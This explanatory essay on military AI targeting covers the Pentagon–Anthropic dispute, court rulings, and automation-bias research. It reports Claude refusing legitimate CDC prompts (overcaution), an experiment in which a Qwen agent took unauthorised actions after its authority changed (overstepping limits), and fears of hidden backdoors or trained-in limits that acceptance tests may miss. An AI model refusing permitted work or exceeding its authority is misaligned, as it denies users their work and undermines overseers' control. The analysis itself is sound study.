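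Under the restriction on autonomous warfare, Claude could help staff find and rank targets, but it could not replace the officer who approves the strike. A target board that carries out a strike after ten minutes unless an officer objects would be harder to classify. The contract might have limited how far a headquarters could move from requiring an officer's consent to relying on an officer's veto, although Anthropic had no way to see such a change.

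On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March under two statutes.

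### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

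The evidence does not support the fear that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The company told the appeals court that it has no kill switch and cannot control how the military uses Claude, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. In the California case, it submitted evidence that after it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot read the prompts that military users type. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and they cannot block an answer.

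A deployed model is static, so it does not drift by itself. Anthropic can change its behaviour only by training a new model, which then has to replace the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each new version before they approve it.

The California court treated these facts as undisputed because the government did not contest them, which doesn't show that an independent engineer inspected the network. The lack of dispute is still strong evidence, because the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and would have been able to look for a backdoor. Government lawyers had every reason to point to one if anyone had found it, but they backed away from the claim that one existed.

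Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

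Such a phone call would mean asking a private company for consent, and a commander could reasonably object to doing that in the middle of a battle. But the call would have been needed only for the two prohibited uses, so an officer who approves each target personally would never have had to make it.

Hidden limits are harder to rule out, because a static model keeps any that were trained into it. As the case went on, the government's lawyers turned to this risk and argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change Claude before delivering it. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

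Known refusals offer limited evidence on this point. In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The episode shows that a trained limit can obstruct a government user with a legitimate task. It does not suggest a concealed limit, since the users could see the refusals.

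### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations separately. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on one statute on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on the other, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Issue | California, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
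| Technical ability | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model | Anthropic can shape a model by training it |
| Motive | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Statutory authority | The law covers an "adversary", which Anthropic was not | The law covers "any person", whatever the motive |

The two rulings are closer on technical ability than their outcomes suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had also dropped the claim of manipulation after deployment in the appeals case. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing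 that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

Under this reasoning, a contract term is a warning about how the next model might behave. Anthropic cannot enforce its ban on autonomous warfare in the version of Claude Gov that the Pentagon already has, but it could train a successor to refuse such tasks. That could endanger an operation only if the Pentagon's tests failed to reveal the refusal before anyone relied on the new model. Judge Lin observed that the government's record did not explain why those tests would be insufficient.

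The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. In Katsas's view, the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The episode appears less serious in the California record. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, nobody identified any step to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

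The courts disagree most sharply about motive. Judge Lin pointed out that on 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a contract. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he designated it a risk. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish the company for criticising them in public. The appeals majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

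Both rulings on authority can stand because they apply different statutes. The California case involved section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Washington case involved the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers any person who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, and that the law applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

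This reading makes some sense, since a commander whose software fails during an attack is in the same danger whatever the supplier's reasons. But suppliers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so the reading could cover almost every supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on similar grounds. She wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. She warned that under the majority's decision, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

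The act requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges in May that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government's side, thinks critics of the designation underrate the Pentagon's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for barring every defence contractor from using Claude in its work for the Pentagon.

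On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Despite Anthropic's win in California, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force until a court or the Pentagon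 changes it.

### What section 2(c) of NSPM-11 would prevent

The White House addressed the same worry in June 2026 in NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered an update of the Pentagon's weapons directive. Section 2(c) is meant to prevent any company from disabling or materially modifying an AI system used for national security without the government's knowledge and approval.

The section directly covers remote disabling and updates. It does less about refusals that a supplier trained into the model before delivery, because a model delivered with a hidden limit has not been modified since the government accepted it. Contract terms also fall outside the section because they don't change the software. The Pentagon dealt with those terms separately in January, when Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

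The word "materially" is open to dispute. A new model may pass every general test and still send reviewers many more nominations at the same threshold, and the supplier could sincerely call this a routine improvement. A contract could settle this in advance by defining a material change as one that changes the number of nominations, refusals or errors on a fixed set of test cases by more than an agreed amount.

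Government approval also delays corrections. If a supplier discovers that its model confuses launchers with lorries, officers will keep receiving the wrong labels until the government approves the correction. A sensible procedure would require an immediate warning to those officers and let the military suspend the faulty function before the replacement is ready.

### How to verify it

The Pentagon could check that a supplier is unable to change a system by hosting the model itself, locking its version and testing it before use. A promise in a contract cannot prove this, and a ban would be more intrusive than these measures.

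Hosting the model inside a government network removes the supplier's direct access if the network blocks outside connections. The simplest check is to cut every link to the supplier for a week and see whether the system still works. This would expose a licence that needs renewal over the internet, or a hidden dependence on the company's servers. A cloud company that runs the government's computers might still be able to switch them off, in which case the government would depend on that company instead of Anthropic.

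Fixing the version of a model prevents a supplier from replacing it unnoticed. When the government accepts a model, engineers can compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The system can recompute the code each time it loads the model and halt if the code has changed. But this fingerprint doesn't cover the standing instructions that guide the model's responses, or the thresholds and filters around it. Those need fingerprints too, because changing an instruction can make an unchanged model refuse requests it used to accept.

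Acceptance tests are the main defence against limits that were there from the start. The Pentagon's evaluators give Claude prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The tests are good at catching common failures but often miss rare ones. If a hidden limit affects one request in 1,000, evaluators who try 1,000 requests drawn at random from real work have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). With 3,000 requests, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

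Those figures assume that the tests resemble later use. If a limit applies only to operations in one country, prompts about other countries will not reveal it, however many evaluators try. Evaluators can look for such limits by changing one detail at a time, such as the country, the date or the type of target, and checking whether the quality of the answer changes. Even a thorough search cannot prove that a model has no hidden limits. The government's lawyers made a similar point in July, calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon's ability to evaluate them was limited (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, it applies to every supplier's models, including those of suppliers that have accepted all lawful uses.

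A military can reduce the damage from a hidden limit by not relying on a single model. It could run two models from different companies on the same images and send any images on which they disagree to an analyst. It could also have crews practise working without either model, which would help after a shutdown, a cyberattack or a power failure.

None of these measures restricts the government. Even if the model runs on a military network, its version is fixed and the supplier has no access to it, an administrator can still change thresholds, access settings and deadlines. Section 2(c) does not restrict such changes, because it concerns what companies do. If a headquarters switches its target board from requiring consent to allowing a veto, the government has made that change, even if nobody has told the officers who use the board.

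## Whether operators catch a wrong recommendation

Some of a system's recommendations will be wrong even if nobody changes its model, thresholds or modes after the military accepts it. The confirmation step protects people from those mistakes only if the officer at the screen notices them. Researchers have measured how often people notice such mistakes, but mostly with students and members of the public rather than serving officers.

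People can rely on software too much in two ways, both of which researchers call automation bias. An error of commission means acting on wrong guidance, as when an officer approves a strike on a lorry because the software mislabelled it as a missile launcher. An error of omission means failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when the officer overlooks a school beside the target. People can also reject a correct recommendation, which is called algorithm aversion.

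A careful officer could show little automation bias and little aversion, refusing nearly every wrong recommendation and accepting nearly every correct one, while a tired officer could do badly at both. A good experiment would therefore count both kinds of mistake, but most count only one.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. To make the groups similar, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

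Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five untimed practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave a first answer, received advice from a supposed team member, and then kept or changed their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random. In some rounds no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

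The main results come from the five easier rounds, and only from those with AI advice. In the harder rounds, the image completely hid one of the three features, so nobody could check the advice against it. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). A statistical model in the same paper gives rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

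The model's rates are about twice as high because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone, which make up about half of the 516 and half of the 1,592. If 258 of the cadets' rounds had wrong advice, 20 switches come to 7.8 per cent. That is close to the model's 8.3 per cent, which is adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The model's rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are therefore the better measure of how often a wrong recommendation changes a reviewer's mind.

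Even those rates leave out some wrong answers, because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. A cadet who mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one and then got the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to switch. That cadet ended up wrong but seems to count as having rejected bad advice. The equivalent on a target board is an officer who makes the same mistake as the model and approves the strike.

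This way of counting also distorts the paper's figures for algorithm aversion, which are 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. The paper says it counts only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals do not fit such a filter. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should be about 519 rounds before filtering, and the paper's table has 516. About half of those had correct advice, so the 229 cases of "aversion" would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More probably, most of those cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

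The figures therefore do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people discount good AI advice more often than they accept bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from people's confidence in their first answer.

The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when testing was unfinished (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but it could not help them in this experiment because tested advisers were wrong as often as untested ones. An "extensively tested" label on a target card could mislead a well-trained officer in the same way if the tests were done on an earlier version of the model.

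### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' lower error rate has several possible explanations. The surveys took place three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets averaged 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. The cadets were also mostly men at one American academy, whereas the public sample was mostly women and came from nine countries.

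A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores and sex, though it does not adjust for country. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but in the model, AI knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues did not train anyone in their experiment, and they write that they cannot prove that training explains the result, although Defense One (2026) reported the study as reassuring news that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. They also could not test errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct an answer. The cadets completed a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus, with no queue of nominations and no commander pressing them to hurry.

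The 702 members of the public came from a larger survey of about 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study which people follow advice. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice from an AI or a human.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI into one score. The estimated chance of people changing their answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the highest score. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer easier to mislead than no introduction.

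However, the curve shows how often people switched, and many switches corrected a mistake because the advice was often right. Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results is a better measure of judgement. They looked at cases where AI advice led people who had done poorly during practice to switch from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of these switches were improvements among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

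This supports teaching officers about AI thoroughly, though people who choose to learn about AI may differ from others in ways that a survey cannot detect. Skill at the task may matter as much. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 per cent of the time. An officer who is good at recognising missile launchers has a reason to question a wrong label, where an expert in machine learning might have none.

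### When the recommendation comes first

In both aircraft surveys, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice. On a target board, the recommendation usually comes first, and an experiment for the US Navy was closer to that order.

The Navy was designing a new Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike could include up to 128 missiles, and when a new target appeared, someone would have to choose quickly which one to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper version of the operator's display on 64 engineering students, who had about 90 minutes of training.

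A grid showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long the student had to decide. In one of each student's two trials, circles on the grid also ranked three possible missiles by how well they fitted the target. For half of the students, the trial with the ranking included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

The ranking made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, yet they spent no longer deciding. In the trials with wrong recommendations, the students had intelligence that the algorithm lacked. This extra information may have made those trials harder, and Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. The result is still worrying for target boards, because one of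 the main reasons for having a confirmation step is that a person may know something the software does not.

People deferred much more often in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a set of experiments from the Wharton business school. The 1,372 participants worked on seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

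In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right but only 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. An officer's confidence in approving a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the officer checked it.

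In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants who had only 30 seconds for each puzzle followed wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for those without a limit. The pooled data from all their experiments showed slightly more deference under time pressure, so haste seems to have had at most a small effect on whether people followed the advice. It did more harm to people who rejected the advice, far fewer of whom found the right answer. That effect matters less for a strike, because an officer can stop it without knowing what the targeted vehicle really is.

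In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected missile-strike planners to rely more on automation when hurried. The planners did use it more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. Together with the Wharton results, this suggests that a longer deadline alone will not make officers much more sceptical. They still need the time, because even a sceptical officer cannot examine an image in two seconds.

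People followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time in the first Wharton experiment but only 18 per cent of the time in the aircraft survey of the public. Part of the gap arises because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers to the puzzles anyway. Wharton participants also chose when to ask for help, so the 80 per cent figure applies to people who wanted it.

The order of the steps may explain some of the remaining difference, since the aircraft survey required an initial answer before showing the recommendation and the puzzles did not. This is a reason to try asking officers what they see before showing them the label. Researchers would have to run the same task in both orders to establish that this works.

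### Rejecting correct information

Rejecting correct information can be as deadly as accepting a wrong label. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement.

The Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the system had the correct data. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian fighter. This does not establish that the system clearly identified the aircraft to the crew as an airliner.

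It is also unclear whether the crew distrusted the data or never took them in. Robert Work's explanation that the commanders were mentally overloaded suggests the latter. The difference affects the remedy, because officers who distrust a system need evidence that it is reliable, while overloaded officers need a display that makes the decisive fact hard to miss.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to trust their system, and they made the opposite mistake by believing a wrong label. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with Aegis to examine how an organisation's policies and procedures contribute to automation bias. Experiments on individuals can't measure this influence. If a headquarters orders its staff to accept any nomination that scores above 95 per cent, an officer who approves a wrong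 one has followed a bad rule, and greater vigilance would not fix that.

People may also become more cautious when a strike could harm civilians. The blog post *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found strong algorithm aversion in military scenarios, especially those with high collateral damage. People can be reluctant to use AI in general and still miss a particular mistake, so this finding is consistent with the experiments in which people followed wrong advice. The laws of war may also require some of that reluctance, because an officer who expects heavy civilian harm should demand better evidence before approving a strike.

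### Better software can weaken the human check

People tend to check less when the software is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An invented example shows how this can reduce the total number of mistakes while the human check almost disappears:

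| Invented case | Recommendations | Wrong ones | Caught by reviewers | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, reviewers catch half the errors | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 98% accurate, reviewers catch a tenth | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 98% accurate, reviewers catch a tenth, three times the volume | 3,000 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Accuracy falls back to 90%, reviewers still catch a tenth | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

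Over 1,000 recommendations, the more accurate system is safer because it would leave 20 errors even if nobody checked its output, while the less accurate system leaves 50 after a fairly good human check. A military that rejected the more accurate system to keep its reviewers alert would be accepting more wrong strikes.

But the reviewers of the better system now stop only two wrong strikes. If they also refuse 5 per cent of the correct recommendations, they block strikes on 49 valid targets. The confirmation step may still be worth having for planned strikes, where a refusal usually causes only a delay. If the targets are missile launchers about to fire, the 49 refusals could lead to more deaths than the two catches prevent.

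The last two rows of the table show why the gain from better software may not last. A headquarters that trusts its software more may use it to process more targets, and at three times the volume the remaining errors rise to 54, slightly more than with the old system. If an update lowers the accuracy to 90 per cent and the reviewers do not adjust, 90 errors remain. The human check is most valuable when the software performs unusually badly, but after months of good performance the reviewers have had little practice at catching mistakes.

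The experiments probably understate this problem, because the advice in the aircraft surveys and the Wharton puzzles was wrong about half the time. An officer using a good system would see errors far less often, for example one in 50 cards, and so would have less reason to look for the next one.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so the payment and feedback had made them better at telling good advice from bad.

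They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Immediate feedback is hard to provide in targeting, because a damage assessment may take days or rely on the same sensors that caused the mistake, and officers may never learn whether a target they refused was genuine. A simulator could provide immediate feedback, but the habits officers form there might not carry over to a real target board.

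Cummings and Guerlain responded to the Tomahawk results by leaving the ranking out of the next prototype. The software would still find the missiles that had enough fuel and the right warhead, but the operator would choose among them without a recommendation. This makes the choice slower but might not make it less accurate, since the ranking had not significantly improved accuracy. The paper does not report a test of the new design.

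Sarter and Schroeder, whom Cummings and Guerlain cite, studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than those without any, but pilots with wrong advice did worse. The researchers recommended displaying the aircraft's condition instead of telling pilots what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. A target board could similarly show what the sensors detected without proposing a strike, but officers would then lose some help in the many cases where the software is right.

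The study quoted by Schneier on Security found that "explainable AI" features, which show the software's reasoning, reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the recommendations. These features can prevent wrong strikes only if they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a convincing explanation of a wrong label could make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 research review, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They report that the most effective designs get users to verify the output for themselves.

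Governments rely heavily on training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks them to train personnel to understand these systems and reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with that approach, but CSET concluded from an aviation case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. To find out what training achieves, a military could randomly assign officers to a course, then count how many wrong recommendations they approve and how many correct ones they refuse.

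## Whether operators notice that the software has changed

An officer who suspects a wrong recommendation can compare it with the evidence, such as when a card is labelled "missile launcher" but the image shows a lorry. If someone has changed the settings of the target board, the officer may have nothing to compare, because every label on the screen can be correct even though clicking, or not responding, now has a different effect.

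If the software is changed so that nominations go ahead when nobody answers them by the deadline, the change can go unnoticed for most of a day. An officer who answers 39 of the day's 40 nominations in time gets the same results for those 39 as under the old setting. Only the nomination left unanswered reveals the change, and by then a crew may be carrying out the strike.

Officers notice more easily when they lose a power, provided they use it. If a new access setting blocks the images, an officer finds out on the next attempt to open one, which could be weeks later for someone who rarely opens them.

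*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, attributes mode confusion to people misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, or being unable to predict what the system will do. One officer might think the board still waits for consent when it no longer does. Another might read "timed approval" without realising that silence counts as approval. A third might understand the setting but not expect the board to switch to it when the queue gets long.

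### Pilots and automated cockpits

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well airline pilots kept track of their automation. Twenty pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training to fly them. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and asked them questions at quiet moments.

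Just before take-off, the 20 pilots had to explain how they would abort it at 40 knots. Sixteen of them forgot that they would have to disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine power, and only three of the 16 remembered when asked directly. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttle levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back. Above that speed, it leaves them where the pilot puts them. The effect of pulling the levers back therefore changes during the take-off run without the pilot pressing a button.

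Near the end of the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols vanished from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a problem.

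Experience helped with routine work. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, and forgot to switch on the mode that would fly the aircraft to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The groups differed little on most other tasks. Some pilots learned of gaps in their knowledge only from the test.

Many of these results come from pilots' answers to questions, and a pilot who forgets a step in conversation might remember it on the runway. But a later experiment recorded pilots' behaviour and found the same weakness. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario while equipment tracked their eyes. They looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indicators showing what the automation was doing, and they often failed to notice when the automation changed modes by itself.

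In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods argue that each mode added to make automation more flexible gives the supervisor one more thing to understand and keep track of. Target boards that let administrators adjust deadlines, batches and thresholds separately have many possible combinations of settings, and most of them have no name that a display could show.

### Missed changes on military displays

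People also miss changes that are plainly visible. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, participants watched a military map for icons that appeared or vanished. They detected 79.6 per cent of changes that happened alone and 69.3 per cent of those that happened alongside two others. When three icons changed at once, participants detected all three only 37 per cent of the time. Officers would face a similar problem if a software update altered a threshold, a deadline and an access setting together.

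Participants noticed new icons more reliably than missing ones, which fits the pilots' slow reaction to the vanished symbols. On a target board, officers would probably notice an added button sooner than a missing warning.

Naval command-and-control personnel using a display of only eight objects needed two or more attempts to pick out the object that had changed in nearly a third of trials. Interruptions make changes harder to notice. In an Army experiment, detection fell below 50 per cent when an icon changed just as the participant finished another task.

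*Enhancing change detection of the unexpected in monitoring tasks* attributes such failures to change blindness (missing a difference between what one sees now and what one saw before) and inattentional blindness (missing something unexpected while attending to something else). An officer who is rightly focused on a vehicle may for that reason overlook a new setting in the corner of the screen.

### People who were asked whether the AI model had changed

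In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had 252 people use face-recognition software to identify portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the software randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 AI model, without announcing any change. After every search from the second onwards, participants judged whether the model was the same as before.

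At the same confidence threshold, the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20. The screen showed the number of results for the current and previous searches side by side, but participants were right in only 48.9 per cent of 1,764 comparisons, about the rate expected from guessing.

Participants recognised 57 per cent of real changes, but they also wrongly reported a change in 62 per cent of cases where the model had stayed the same. They relied mostly on how accurate the results seemed, and the number of results had no significant effect on their judgements. One participant inferred from the matches that the model was now considering "ethnic features", although it had not changed.

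In all but one case, each search used a new photograph, so ordinary differences between photographs hid the difference between models. Targeting has the same problem because vehicles, weather and camera angles change from day to day. The participants were amateurs who did only eight searches, and officers who had used one model for months might do better. But Mohanty and colleagues told participants to look for a change, and nobody prompts an officer to do that after each nomination.

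Large groups of users sometimes notice faults that a supplier has missed. In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made Anthropic's Claude give worse answers. Internal checks did not catch them promptly, and the company identified the causes only after many users complained, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some users noticed the change but wrongly suspected that Anthropic had secretly changed the model or was limiting its quality to save capacity, which the company denied. Armed forces could collect reports of odd behaviour in the same way, though the Civil War experiment suggests that many would be false alarms.

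### No direct test of a changed permission

No published experiment appears to have changed an operator's permissions or confirmation requirement during an AI-supported task and measured whether the operator noticed, although several have come close.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day, such as sorting email and planning a trip. Some approved or refused each action themselves, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some wrote standing rules for it. Each participant kept the same arrangement all day, so there was no change to notice.

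*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) did change authority partway through a task, but its subjects were AI agents. Some received no signal, some received a notice and some could query a status tool. A version of the AI model Qwen completed 15 unauthorised actions. In 12 of them, it sent the action together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. Officers could likewise act on a batch of nominations before a notice reached them.

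The other experiments carry over only in part. The pilots are the best match for trained professionals, but they know that an autopilot has modes, whereas an officer may not know that the target board has any. The map experiments used visible events, and people watching for them still missed 20 to 30 per cent. Officers would probably be less likely to notice a deadline edit that moves nothing on the screen. But some changes have effects that officers could hardly miss. If a lower threshold tripled the number of nominations overnight, they would notice the extra work, though not necessarily its cause.

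### How Boeing gave software more power over the 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original design worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single sensor could trigger this version.

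In March of that year, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) found that key officials who decided on pilot training did not know how much more powerful the software had become.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a MAX with a miscalibrated sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain attributed the movement to the speed trim system, an older function that moves the same part of the tail. He did not mention the cut-off switches the crew had used to stop it. In its final report (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee listed this missing information among the factors that contributed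 to the aircraft's crash the next day.

The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

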